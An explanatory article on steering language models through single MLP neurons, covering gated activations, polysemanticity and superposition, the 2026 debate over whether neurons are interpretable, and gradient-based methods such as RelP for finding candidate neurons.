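# Steering a language model through a single neuron: limits set by neurons that encode several features and by effects confined to some inputs

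## Neurons, their outputs and what it means to steer one

Single-neuron steering changes what a language model writes by altering one neuron's output, a single number, while the model runs. A mid-sized model has several hundred thousand neurons. Steering requires no retraining and leaves the weights unchanged, so the original behaviour returns as soon as the alteration stops. Researchers use it to find out what a neuron contributes to an answer, and can also use it to control, for example, the form of a verb or the language of a reply. The method is limited because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a change aimed at one of them can disturb the others. Another limit is that the change often affects the output on only a fraction of inputs.

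### From text to a choice between words

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, the example in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), and several thousand in larger models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, called a "feed-forward layer" or FFN in some papers), which processes each token's vector separately.

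Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so every token carries a running sum from the bottom of the model to the top. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write it out for the stream after layer ℓ:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1…ℓ} (Attn_k + MLP_k)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the updates from the blocks so far. Changing one neuron alters a small part of one term, but every later block takes the altered stream as input and may compute a different update from it.

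After the last layer the unembedding, a final matrix, converts the stream at the last token into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where z_v is the logit of token v. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. What carries information is the difference between two of them, the logit margin. Take the text "The teachers" and the candidates "are" and "is". The margin z_are − z_is equals log p(are) − log p(is), because the denominator cancels. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the difference in log-probabilities for sentences of this kind, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the difference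 in logits; the two are the same number.

With a margin of 2, "are" is about 7.4 times as probable as "is" (e² ≈ 7.4). An intervention that reduces the margin by 1.5 leaves "are" about 1.6 times as probable as "is". Someone who checked only which word was more probable would see no change, even though the intervention had removed three quarters of the margin.

### What a neuron adds

An MLP block works in two steps. It maps the token's vector to a longer list of numbers, the hidden layer, and applies a nonlinear function to each of them. Then a second matrix, the down-projection, maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, taken after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. The number it takes at a given token is its activation. Each neuron also has its own column of the down-projection, a vector that stays fixed once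 training ends, and this is its write direction. The block therefore adds to the stream

MLP output = Σ_i a_i w_i

that is, the sum over all neurons of activation times write direction (some models also add a constant vector). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) reads the same formula as a kind of memory: each neuron has a key, and the match between key and input sets how much of the neuron's stored vector goes into the output.

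In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, each MLP block has 4,864 neurons and the stream has 896 coordinates, according to *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026). At most 896 directions in the stream can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' write directions must overlap. Pushing along one therefore also pushes, to some degree, along others.

According to the formula, steering a neuron by adding a fixed amount δ to its activation at every token adds δ·w_i to the stream at each token and changes nothing else at that layer. Adding that vector directly to the stream therefore gives the same model output as editing the activation.

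How the activation comes about depends on the kind of block. Under ReLU, a common nonlinearity in earlier models, negative inputs become zero, so a neuron either adds its write direction or does nothing. Most current models have a gated block instead. The most widely adopted variety is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists for Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give its activation as

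a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the token's stream vector after normalisation. Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z: close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative. Suppose the gate's product is 4, so that Swish gives about 3.9. If the other product is 3, the activation is about 11.8. If it is −3, the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron subtracts its write direction from the stream. With a gate product of −4 the activation shrinks to roughly 0.2 in size, whichever sign the other factor has.

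The effect of steering a gated neuron depends on the sign of its activation. Adding a positive δ to a strongly negative activation weakens the neuron's contribution, while doubling the activation strengthens the contribution in its existing direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count every gated neuron as two features, one per sign, because at high activations each sign corresponds to its own input direction. This direction is the sum of the two input vectors for positive activations and their difference for negative ones, and the sum and difference are roughly at right angles.

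### Why these coordinates matter more than others

The choice of coordinates for the hidden layer affects what the network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU returns (1, 0). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same pair of inputs is (√2, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers call a coordinate system that the nonlinearity singles out in this way a privileged basis.

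The coordinates of the residual stream do not each pass through their own nonlinearity, and neither do those of an MLP block's output after the down-projection. The blocks reach these coordinates only through matrices. One could rotate the whole stream, counter-rotate every matrix that touches it, and get the same predictions (normalisation aside), although coordinate 512, for example, would hold something different. There is therefore no architectural reason for a meaningful quantity to line up with a particular coordinate. There is a reason for one to line up with a neuron in the MLP's hidden layer, because it then has a nonlinearity to itself.

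Trained models depart somewhat from this picture. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes outlier dimensions in the residual stream, and a March 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* compares the theory with newer findings that call it into question. The distinction still matters a lot in practice. Arora and colleagues used four sets of subject–verb agreement sentences to search Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of coordinates that preserve the margin between the two verb forms while all the other coordinates are held at their average values. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates. The model, sentences and scoring method were the same for both, so the difference comes from the choice of coordinate. With a better way of scoring neurons, about 200 of them preserved almost the whole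 margin.

### One word for several units

The literature uses "neuron" for all of these things. Marks and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean any coordinate direction of a model's internal spaces, with or without a nonlinearity before it. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, they needed around 1,500 such units to explain half of the model's performance on verb agreement, while fewer than 100 features from sparse autoencoders (networks that learn to rewrite activations as a few active units out of a large set) explained most of it. This is much weaker evidence against neurons than it seems, because such comparisons use the MLP's output coordinates as their neurons, a choice that Arora and colleagues found puts neurons at a large disadvantage.

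Some recent steering papers use "neuron" for units other than MLP neurons. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) changes 64 "neurons" to make three models perform tasks such as English–French translation without worked examples in the prompt, with average accuracy ranging from 0.86 to 0.98. These neurons are coordinates of attention-head outputs, so the result, though strong for a small intervention, is not evidence about MLP neurons. It also concerns sets of units far more than single ones. In *TopK Language Models* (2025), which studies a special type of model, a "neuron" is an entry in a layer's activation vector. Adding a constant to one such entry turns a story that begins "Once upon a time," towards work or energy.

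Even within the MLP's hidden layer, papers differ in what they count as an active neuron. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) treats a neuron as active when the output of the activation function exceeds zero. In a gated block, that output is only the gate, which is then multiplied by a second factor. A neuron can therefore count as active and still subtract its write direction if the second factor is negative, or contribute almost nothing if that factor is near zero. When two papers disagree about how many neurons a behaviour needs, or how often a neuron is active, it helps to check first whether they counted the same things.

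### Features, steering and ablation

A feature is a property of the input, or of the coming output, that the model represents and uses. A plausible example is "the subject of this sentence is plural". Barez and colleagues require both that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and that it have a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated features. Suppose a neuron has high activations on the names of months and also on closing brackets in computer code. Turning it down to change how a model writes dates might also cause unbalanced brackets in the model's programs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) cautions that whether a neuron is called polysemantic depends on what one counts as a single feature rather than a combination of related ones. It also depends on which activations one looks at. Shabalin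 and Piotrowski found that the highest activations of a neuron were about as easy to assign to one meaning as those of purpose-trained units, but that the results were mixed when they sampled from the whole range. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons, though Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

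Steering means changing a model's internal activations during a run to change its output. Ablation is a special case that disables a neuron by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. If ablating a neuron on "The teachers" shrinks the margin of "are" over "is", the neuron contributed to the plural verb on that input.

Arora and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a single MLP neuron. They wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They chose neuron 8079 of layer 23, whose automatic description mentions the word "is" in references to state capitals. Then they multiplied its activation by factors from 0 (ablation) to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. On most of the questions, scaling this neuron could switch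 the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

The switch occurs on a majority of the questions but not all of them, so it is a subpopulation effect, meaning an effect that is confined to some inputs or much larger on them than on the rest. On the other questions, the margin may still have shrunk without reaching zero. To find out, one has to compare the output with and without the change on each question, since an average over all 50 would blend the two groups.

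### The sentiment neuron

The idea of steering a model through a single unit predates the dominance of transformers. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected recurrent networks by hand. These networks process text step by step and carry a state vector forward, and some of their units turned out to track quotation marks, brackets and line length. The most striking case came from OpenAI, where Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews for *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained it only to predict the next byte of text, without labels for which reviews were favourable.

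One unit nonetheless tracked sentiment. A simple threshold on that unit separated positive from negative IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at +1 or −1 throughout generation, the network wrote reviews with the corresponding tone.

This result understandably made single neurons look like natural controls, but the case was favourable. The unit was part of a recurrent network's state, so the value it was fixed at was present at every step. The training text was all of one genre, in which sentiment helps to predict nearly everything that follows. Radford and colleagues suspected that the architecture also played a part, because the network's gates act on each coordinate separately. As in the argument for a privileged basis, this may encourage features to line up with single units.

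The control was also imperfect from the start. Reviews written with the unit at −1 sometimes contained cheerful sentences, and one opens with "Great little item." Radford and colleagues thought this might be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. Their evidence for control was a page of random samples. They did not count how often the tone came out as intended or test what else about the text had changed. Anyone who wants to use a neuron in a present-day model has to do both, and to find out what else the neuron does and on which inputs changing it matters.

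## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. To predict text well, a model has to track names, idioms, verb forms, file formats and many other things, and it has fewer neurons than things worth tracking. On this account, features therefore lie along overlapping directions, and each neuron carries a share of several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out when superposition benefits a model and produced it in networks small enough to inspect completely. In autumn 2026 the explanation drew serious criticism. The dispute matters for steering because the two sides expect the side effects of steering a neuron to appear in different places.

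### More directions than dimensions

A block with n neurons produces n activations at each token, which define a point in n-dimensional space. A feature present at strength x moves this point by x along the feature's direction. If that direction is the axis of one neuron, only that neuron's activation changes with the feature. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another, so the block can represent at most n features without overlap.

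Near-right angles leave much more room. Suppose one draws directions at random, with every coordinate either +1/√n or −1/√n. The cosine of the angle between two of them (0 at a right angle, 1 for identical directions) is then an average of n random signs. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that it exceeds ε in size to 2·exp(−ε²n/2). Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so a set in which every pair stays within ε must exist as long as

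N ≤ exp(ε²n/4)

For a fixed tolerance ε, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. For the 4,864 neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tolerance of 0.1 allows at least 190,000 directions, or 39 per neuron, and a tolerance of 0.2 allows more than 10²¹. At 0.05, the formula guarantees only about 20, fewer than the 4,864 exactly perpendicular directions that already exist. The bound is therefore useful only when n is many times larger than 1/ε².

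Sharing neurons among features causes interference. A later layer detects a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction (multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up). Present features also contribute to the dot products of absent ones, in proportion to the cosine between their directions. With 50 random directions active at strength 1 in the 4,864-neuron block, these contributions mostly cancel and leave a typical error of √(50/4864), or about 0.1. A neuron that responds only above 0.5 filters out errors of that size. With 2,000 directions active, the typical error is 0.64, and the same threshold often fails to filter it out.

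Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens. This is plausible for language because a feature for chess openings or Portuguese surnames is inactive on almost every page. Sparsity limits how many features are active together, and the nonlinearity removes most of the small errors that remain.

### Three features in two neurons

A very small case shows what this does to steering. Two neurons carry three features along the directions

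A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.71, 0.71)

where the first coordinate is the activation of neuron 1 and 0.71 stands for 1/√2. A later layer reads out whichever feature has the largest dot product. For an input with C, that is C with 1, ahead of A and B with 0.71 each. Suppose someone wants to remove A, finds that neuron 1 responds strongly to it, and changes that neuron.

| Feature in the input | No change | Neuron 1 set to 0 | Neuron 1 halved | 0.5 added to neuron 1 |
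|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 0): nothing left | (0.5, 0): weaker A | (1.5, 0): stronger A |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1): B | (0, 1): B | (0.5, 1): read as C |
| C | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71): read as B | (0.35, 0.71): weaker C | (1.21, 0.71): stronger C |

Setting neuron 1 to zero does delete A. It also turns C into (0, 0.71), which the later layer reads as B.

No other multiplier changes A alone. Multiplying neuron 1 by s turns A into (s, 0) and C into (0.71s, 0.71). C stays the same only when s is 1, which leaves A unchanged too. The later layer identifies C as B when s is below 0.41 and as A when s is above 2.41. Between those values it still identifies C, but at the wrong strength unless s is 1. Adding a constant to neuron 1 is worse in one respect, because it also changes inputs that contain only B.

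Editing neuron 1 only at certain activations also fails, because A at strength 0.71 and C at strength 1 both put neuron 1 at 0.71 and so can't be told apart from that neuron alone. A linear edit to both neurons fails too. Since C equals 0.71A + 0.71B, any linear edit that deletes A and preserves B turns C into 0.71B. A conditional rule could set neuron 1 to zero only when neuron 2 is at zero, but this works only until A and B occur together, when it leaves A in place. Any rule that preserves C must do the same when A and B are each at 0.71, because they then give exactly the same activations as C.

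In a block with thousands of neurons, the overlaps can be much smaller than 0.71, but each feature may also have shares in many more neurons. A feature with equal shares in 100 neurons has a coordinate of 0.1 on each. Setting one of them to zero lowers the feature's dot product by 0.01, or 1%. Changing a single neuron then gives hardly any control over the target feature and still disturbs every other feature with a share in that neuron.

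### When small networks pack features together

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to find out when superposition appears. The input is a list of n artificial features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the network has to restore the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

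Training minimises the sum of squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance, Σ I_i(x_i − x′_i)². The columns of W are the feature directions, and the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the dot products between different directions, which measure interference.

A network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance stored more of the features as they became sparser. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

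A case with two features and one dimension shows why such changes are abrupt. The network can use the dimension for one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions. If both are equally important and each is present with probability p, dropping one gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4, the variance of the missing feature. Storing both, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias, gives an error of p²/3, because errors arise only when both are present. Storing both gives the smaller error whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its error is about a ninth as large. As p falls through 4/7, the second feature's weight in the better solution jumps from 0 to −1.

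Elhage and colleagues call this switch a phase change. They found it by comparing the losses of candidate solutions and by training networks. The value of p at which it occurs also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, storing it lowers the loss only when p is below 0.16.

The compressed layer of these networks has no nonlinearity and therefore no privileged basis, so strictly speaking its units are not neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network to output the absolute value of every feature. When features were dense, each neuron encoded a single feature, and the less important features were not encoded. As sparsity rose, some neurons became polysemantic, meaning that they encoded several features, and at high sparsity most were.

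Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". If language models do follow the same pattern, a frequent and important feature, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, is more likely to have its own neuron than a rare one, such as the birthplace of a minor composer.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several things even when the network has more than enough neurons for its features. Suppose two neurons carry only two features, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The features don't interfere, because their directions are at right angles, but both neurons respond to both features. Zeroing either neuron therefore halves both features. Moving both neurons together along one of the two directions changes that feature and leaves the other exactly as it was. With more features than neurons, no choice of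 direction isolates a feature this completely.

Steering is harder when a neuron encodes features nonlinearly. For example, a neuron's activation might be near 1 after the name of a month and near 3 inside brackets in computer code. A later layer with two thresholds can tell these cases apart, even though neither has its own direction. Halving the activation inside brackets would bring it to 1.5, which is closer to the value for months, so the size of the change determines which of the two meanings the rest of the model responds to.

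A neuron can look polysemantic but have only one meaning if the network uses a compositional code, in which each neuron represents one attribute of the things described. Suppose a neuron responds to "scissors", "police" and "the Alps". These words are unrelated in topic, but all three take a plural verb. An observer who sorts the neuron's inputs by topic would miss this shared attribute. Steering the neuron would change verb agreement after all three words, which is the desired effect if the goal is to steer agreement.

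Chance in training can also play a part. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made small networks more monosemantic (closer to one feature per neuron) without raising the loss by changing which local minimum training ended in, so at least some of the polysemanticity in those networks was avoidable. The more monosemantic minima had moderately negative biases, and the researchers used this to build highly monosemantic networks.

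Activation on inputs that look unrelated is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is in superposition. It is still reason enough to be careful when steering with that neuron, because the side effects occur whether or not superposition causes them.

### What early counts found in language models

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons responding to a single feature were rare in large language models. The following year, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested this with sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe is limited to k neurons. If a probe using one neuron predicts a feature nearly as well as a probe using many, that neuron is nearly dedicated to the feature.

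The study tested over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, it found features spread over small groups of polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, it found neurons that seemed dedicated to broad properties of the context, such as the language of the text. On average, representations became sparser in larger models. These results are now dated, and a probe that shows a neuron separates, say, French from other text in a labelled dataset cannot show what else the neuron responds to outside that dataset.

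Attempts to count interpretable neurons directly gave much worse results. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project the same year, a language model wrote explanations for neurons, and by the most generous measure about 1.7% of them were interpretable. Because of results like these, many researchers turned from neurons towards sparse autoencoders.

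### The case that neurons are cleaner than believed

Both figures appear in Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues against the conclusion drawn from them. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the AI startup Goodfire, offers an informal working hypothesis that most apparent polysemanticity comes from one rule spreading to neighbouring cases, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated responses.

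The essay's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that supplied the standard examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, leaving its size and training data unchanged, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, retraining a network of the same size should not have helped.

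He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This contradicts superposition, which predicts that networks with fewer neurons will have more sharing among unrelated features.

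Cammarata also reinterprets the original examples. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and this became the first published case of superposition. For this to be useful, later neurons would have to recover the car feature from the dog neurons' combined activity. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network does this, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cats and cars, was detecting a V shape that the two share.

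Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes some of the remaining confusion to tools. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

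In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each token, the language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, which were positive ones above the 97th percentile and negative ones below the 3rd.

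To find out what those activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. They then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one whose causal effect far outweighed that of the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Where a neuron's activations were strong, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The descriptions also helped in writing text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

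Support from outside the company came in late November with *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, to whom the fourth Gospel is attributed. It adds "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by topic. Its automatic description covers only the inputs that activate it and does not mention the name.

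Arora and colleagues found that neurons yield circuits as sparse as those from SAE features, which is also consistent with this view. Together, these results make it hard to argue that most neurons in current models encode arbitrary mixtures of features. They provide much less evidence about whether one can safely steer a model through a given neuron.

### How far the new counts reach

The jump from 1.7% to 90% is partly due to a change in what researchers count. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Counting poles also makes neurons look cleaner. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles, but doubling its activation strengthens both effects. In a model with 500,000 neurons, and so a million poles, the 2–4% that nobody has explained is still 20,000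 to 40,000 poles.

A good description of a neuron's strong activations gives little information about the rest of its range, where Shabalin and Piotrowski got mixed results. Adding a constant to a neuron at every token mostly changes it where it was weakly active, outside the region that Tigges and colleagues described best. Random text is also an easy comparison for the judge model, because a description can score well if it covers a neuron's main function but omits a rare second one. Such a test could miss the tornado mode of the Colorado neuron, for example. Tigges and colleagues state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

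The sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, counting how many neurons each model must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of models without a mixture-of-experts design, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

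Tigges and colleagues left the always-on expert untouched in the Qwen model they tested. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

These results weaken the headline number more than the main argument. A large model that keeps more neurons active may be using more knowledge, and each neuron could still encode a single feature. A more damaging finding, also by inneratom-ai, is that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When a standard clustering method replaced the router in sorting the same tokens, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the inputs. It is still unclear whether this holds for the model that Tigges and colleagues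 used, because its routing depends much less on which token it is handling.

Other critics disputed the essay's broader promise. The news report on the essay quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Potts's criticism was fair to the part about language models in October, but the companion paper, published three weeks later, provides measurements that address some of it. Hilton's objection is about understanding whole models and would still apply if every neuron had exactly one meaning.

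In a blog post replying to both Goodfire pieces, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field's original aim was to explain and predict behaviour in unexpected situations. This matters for steering because a neuron that appears to have one function on ordinary web text may have another on legal contracts or Finnish poetry.

A neuron with a single meaning can also have several uses. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* that a single neuron may participate in several mechanisms. The John neuron's output has a single meaning, but turning the neuron down to change an answer about the Gospel could also change an answer about password cracking.

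### Observations that would separate the two views

The two explanations differ on why particular meanings end up in the same neuron. Under superposition, meanings share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, and the grouping is otherwise arbitrary. Under recursive generalisation, one meaning developed from the other. If Cammarata is right, the side effects of steering a neuron should fall mainly on neighbouring patterns, which can be guessed, but if superposition is the main cause, they may affect unrelated patterns too.

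A proposed common rule should predict responses to new inputs. If the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, it should respond to V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars, and respond less to a cat whose V is hidden. Without such a test, the V shape is an explanation fitted to examples already seen, and people can find a link between almost any two things. The test does not suit every case, because no rule about letters leads from "diy" to "do it yourself". In such cases, researchers have to follow the neuron through training to see whether the later response branches off from the earlier one. Cammarata reports finding this branching everywhere he has looked.

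Training the same model several times from different random starting points would also test whether features are grouped arbitrarily. If they are, a feature should share its neuron with different features in each run. If months and closing brackets shared a neuron in run after run, something would have to connect them. Training language models of different widths on the same text would extend Cammarata's experiment with image networks. The narrower models should have more neurons that respond to unrelated pairs if superposition is the cause, and neurons that respond to broader categories if Cammarata's account is right.

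The most direct evidence for superposition would be a circuit that depends on it. Researchers would need to find a feature spread over neurons whose main functions are unrelated, identify the later neurons that recover the feature from their combined activity, and show that disabling those neurons removes the feature's effect on the output. Finding one such circuit would show that this happens, and searching through many randomly chosen features would show how often.

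inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure. The result will be most informative if the labellers judge whether two responses are related without knowing whether they come from the same neuron or from two neurons picked at random.

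## Finding candidate neurons and checking what else they respond to

Steering with a single neuron starts with a shortlist of perhaps a few dozen candidates. Some searches look for neurons whose activation correlates with the behaviour, while others take more compute and estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. Both kinds use prompts about the behaviour, so finding out what a neuron does on other text takes a separate search.

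### Neurons that go along with a behaviour

The cheapest method takes two sets of prompts that differ in one property, such as sentences with plural and with singular subjects, and compares each neuron's average activation on them:

D_i = mean of a_i over plural prompts − mean of a_i over singular prompts

One run per prompt gives the result for every neuron at once. Dividing D_i by the neuron's standard deviation makes neurons with different ranges comparable.

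The method assumes that the two sets of prompts differ only in number. If the plural sentences are also longer, it will find neurons that track length. It misses neurons whose activation rises on some plural prompts and falls on others, because the changes cancel in the average. It also gives a score of zero to a neuron that helps produce singular and plural verbs alike, since that neuron is equally active in both sets, even if the model can't produce a verb without it.

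A sparse probe, limited to k neurons, costs more because it needs labelled examples and a fitting step:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ_{i∈S} c_i a_i

Here p is the probability that the subject is plural, S is the chosen set of neurons, and b and the c_i are the fitted numbers. With k = 1, the probe ranks neurons by how well each separates the two classes on its own, so a neuron with a large average difference but erratic activations moves down the ranking. With a larger k, it can also find neurons that are informative only in combination. The probe assumes that the property shows up as a weighted sum of activations. If two neurons carry the same information, it may select only one of them.

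Neither method shows that the model uses the neuron. Later layers may not use an activation even if it tracks plural subjects perfectly, and changing it would then have no effect on the verb.

### Estimating what each neuron contributes

Activation patching tests this directly. For the pair "The parents" (x) and "The parent" (x′), the method runs the model on x, replaces one neuron's activation with its value on x′, and measures how much the margin between "are" and "is" changes. This requires a separate run for every neuron and every pair, which is too slow to search the whole model. Three approximations use gradients instead.

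Gradient attribution, also called attribution patching, multiplies the difference in activation by the slope of the margin m at x:

G_i = (a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) · ∂m/∂a_i

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every neuron, assuming the margin changes linearly between the two activations.

Integrated gradients drops that assumption by averaging the slope over n points on the way from one activation to the other:

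IG_i = (a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) · (1/n) Σ_{j=1…n} ∂m/∂a_i, with the slope taken at a_i(x′) + (j/n)(a_i(x) − a_i(x′))

If only one neuron moves at a time, this score approaches the patching result as the number of steps, n, grows. But moving neurons one at a time would take more computation than patching, so in practice many neurons move together and share the backward passes, which makes the score approximate again. Arora and colleagues used ten steps.

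Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, proposed relevance patching, which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time. It keeps the form of gradient attribution but takes the slope from a simplified model:

R_i = (a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) · ∂m̃/∂a_i

The simplified model gives the same output on x, but its backward pass treats the divisor in each normalisation, the sigmoid inside Swish, and the attention weights as constants. Where a gated neuron multiplies two factors, RelP halves the slope, because the product would otherwise be counted once for each factor. RelP needs only one backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as gradient attribution.

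Gradient attribution, integrated gradients and RelP can disagree. Suppose a candidate affects the margin only through one later Swish function, whose input is −a, and a is 1.28 on x and 0 on x′. Swish(−1.28) is about −0.28 and Swish(0) is 0, so the candidate's true contribution is about −0.28. Gradient attribution gives 0 because Swish reaches its lowest point at −1.28, where its slope is zero. Integrated gradients with ten steps gives −0.25. RelP freezes the sigmoid at 0.22 and gives the exact contribution, −1.28 × 0.22, or about −0.28.

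RelP succeeds in that case because a is 0 on x′. If a is −2 on x′ instead, the true difference is −2.04, integrated gradients gives −1.86, and RelP gives −0.71. RelP's error is large because the sigmoid value it freezes is far from correct at the other end of the range.

In real models, RelP has done much better than this second case might suggest. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared gradient attribution and RelP with actual patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for gradient attribution and 0.956 for RelP. They summed the scores over all the coordinates of each output, so the test shows that RelP finds the right layers and tokens but is weaker evidence that it ranks the neurons within a layer correctly.

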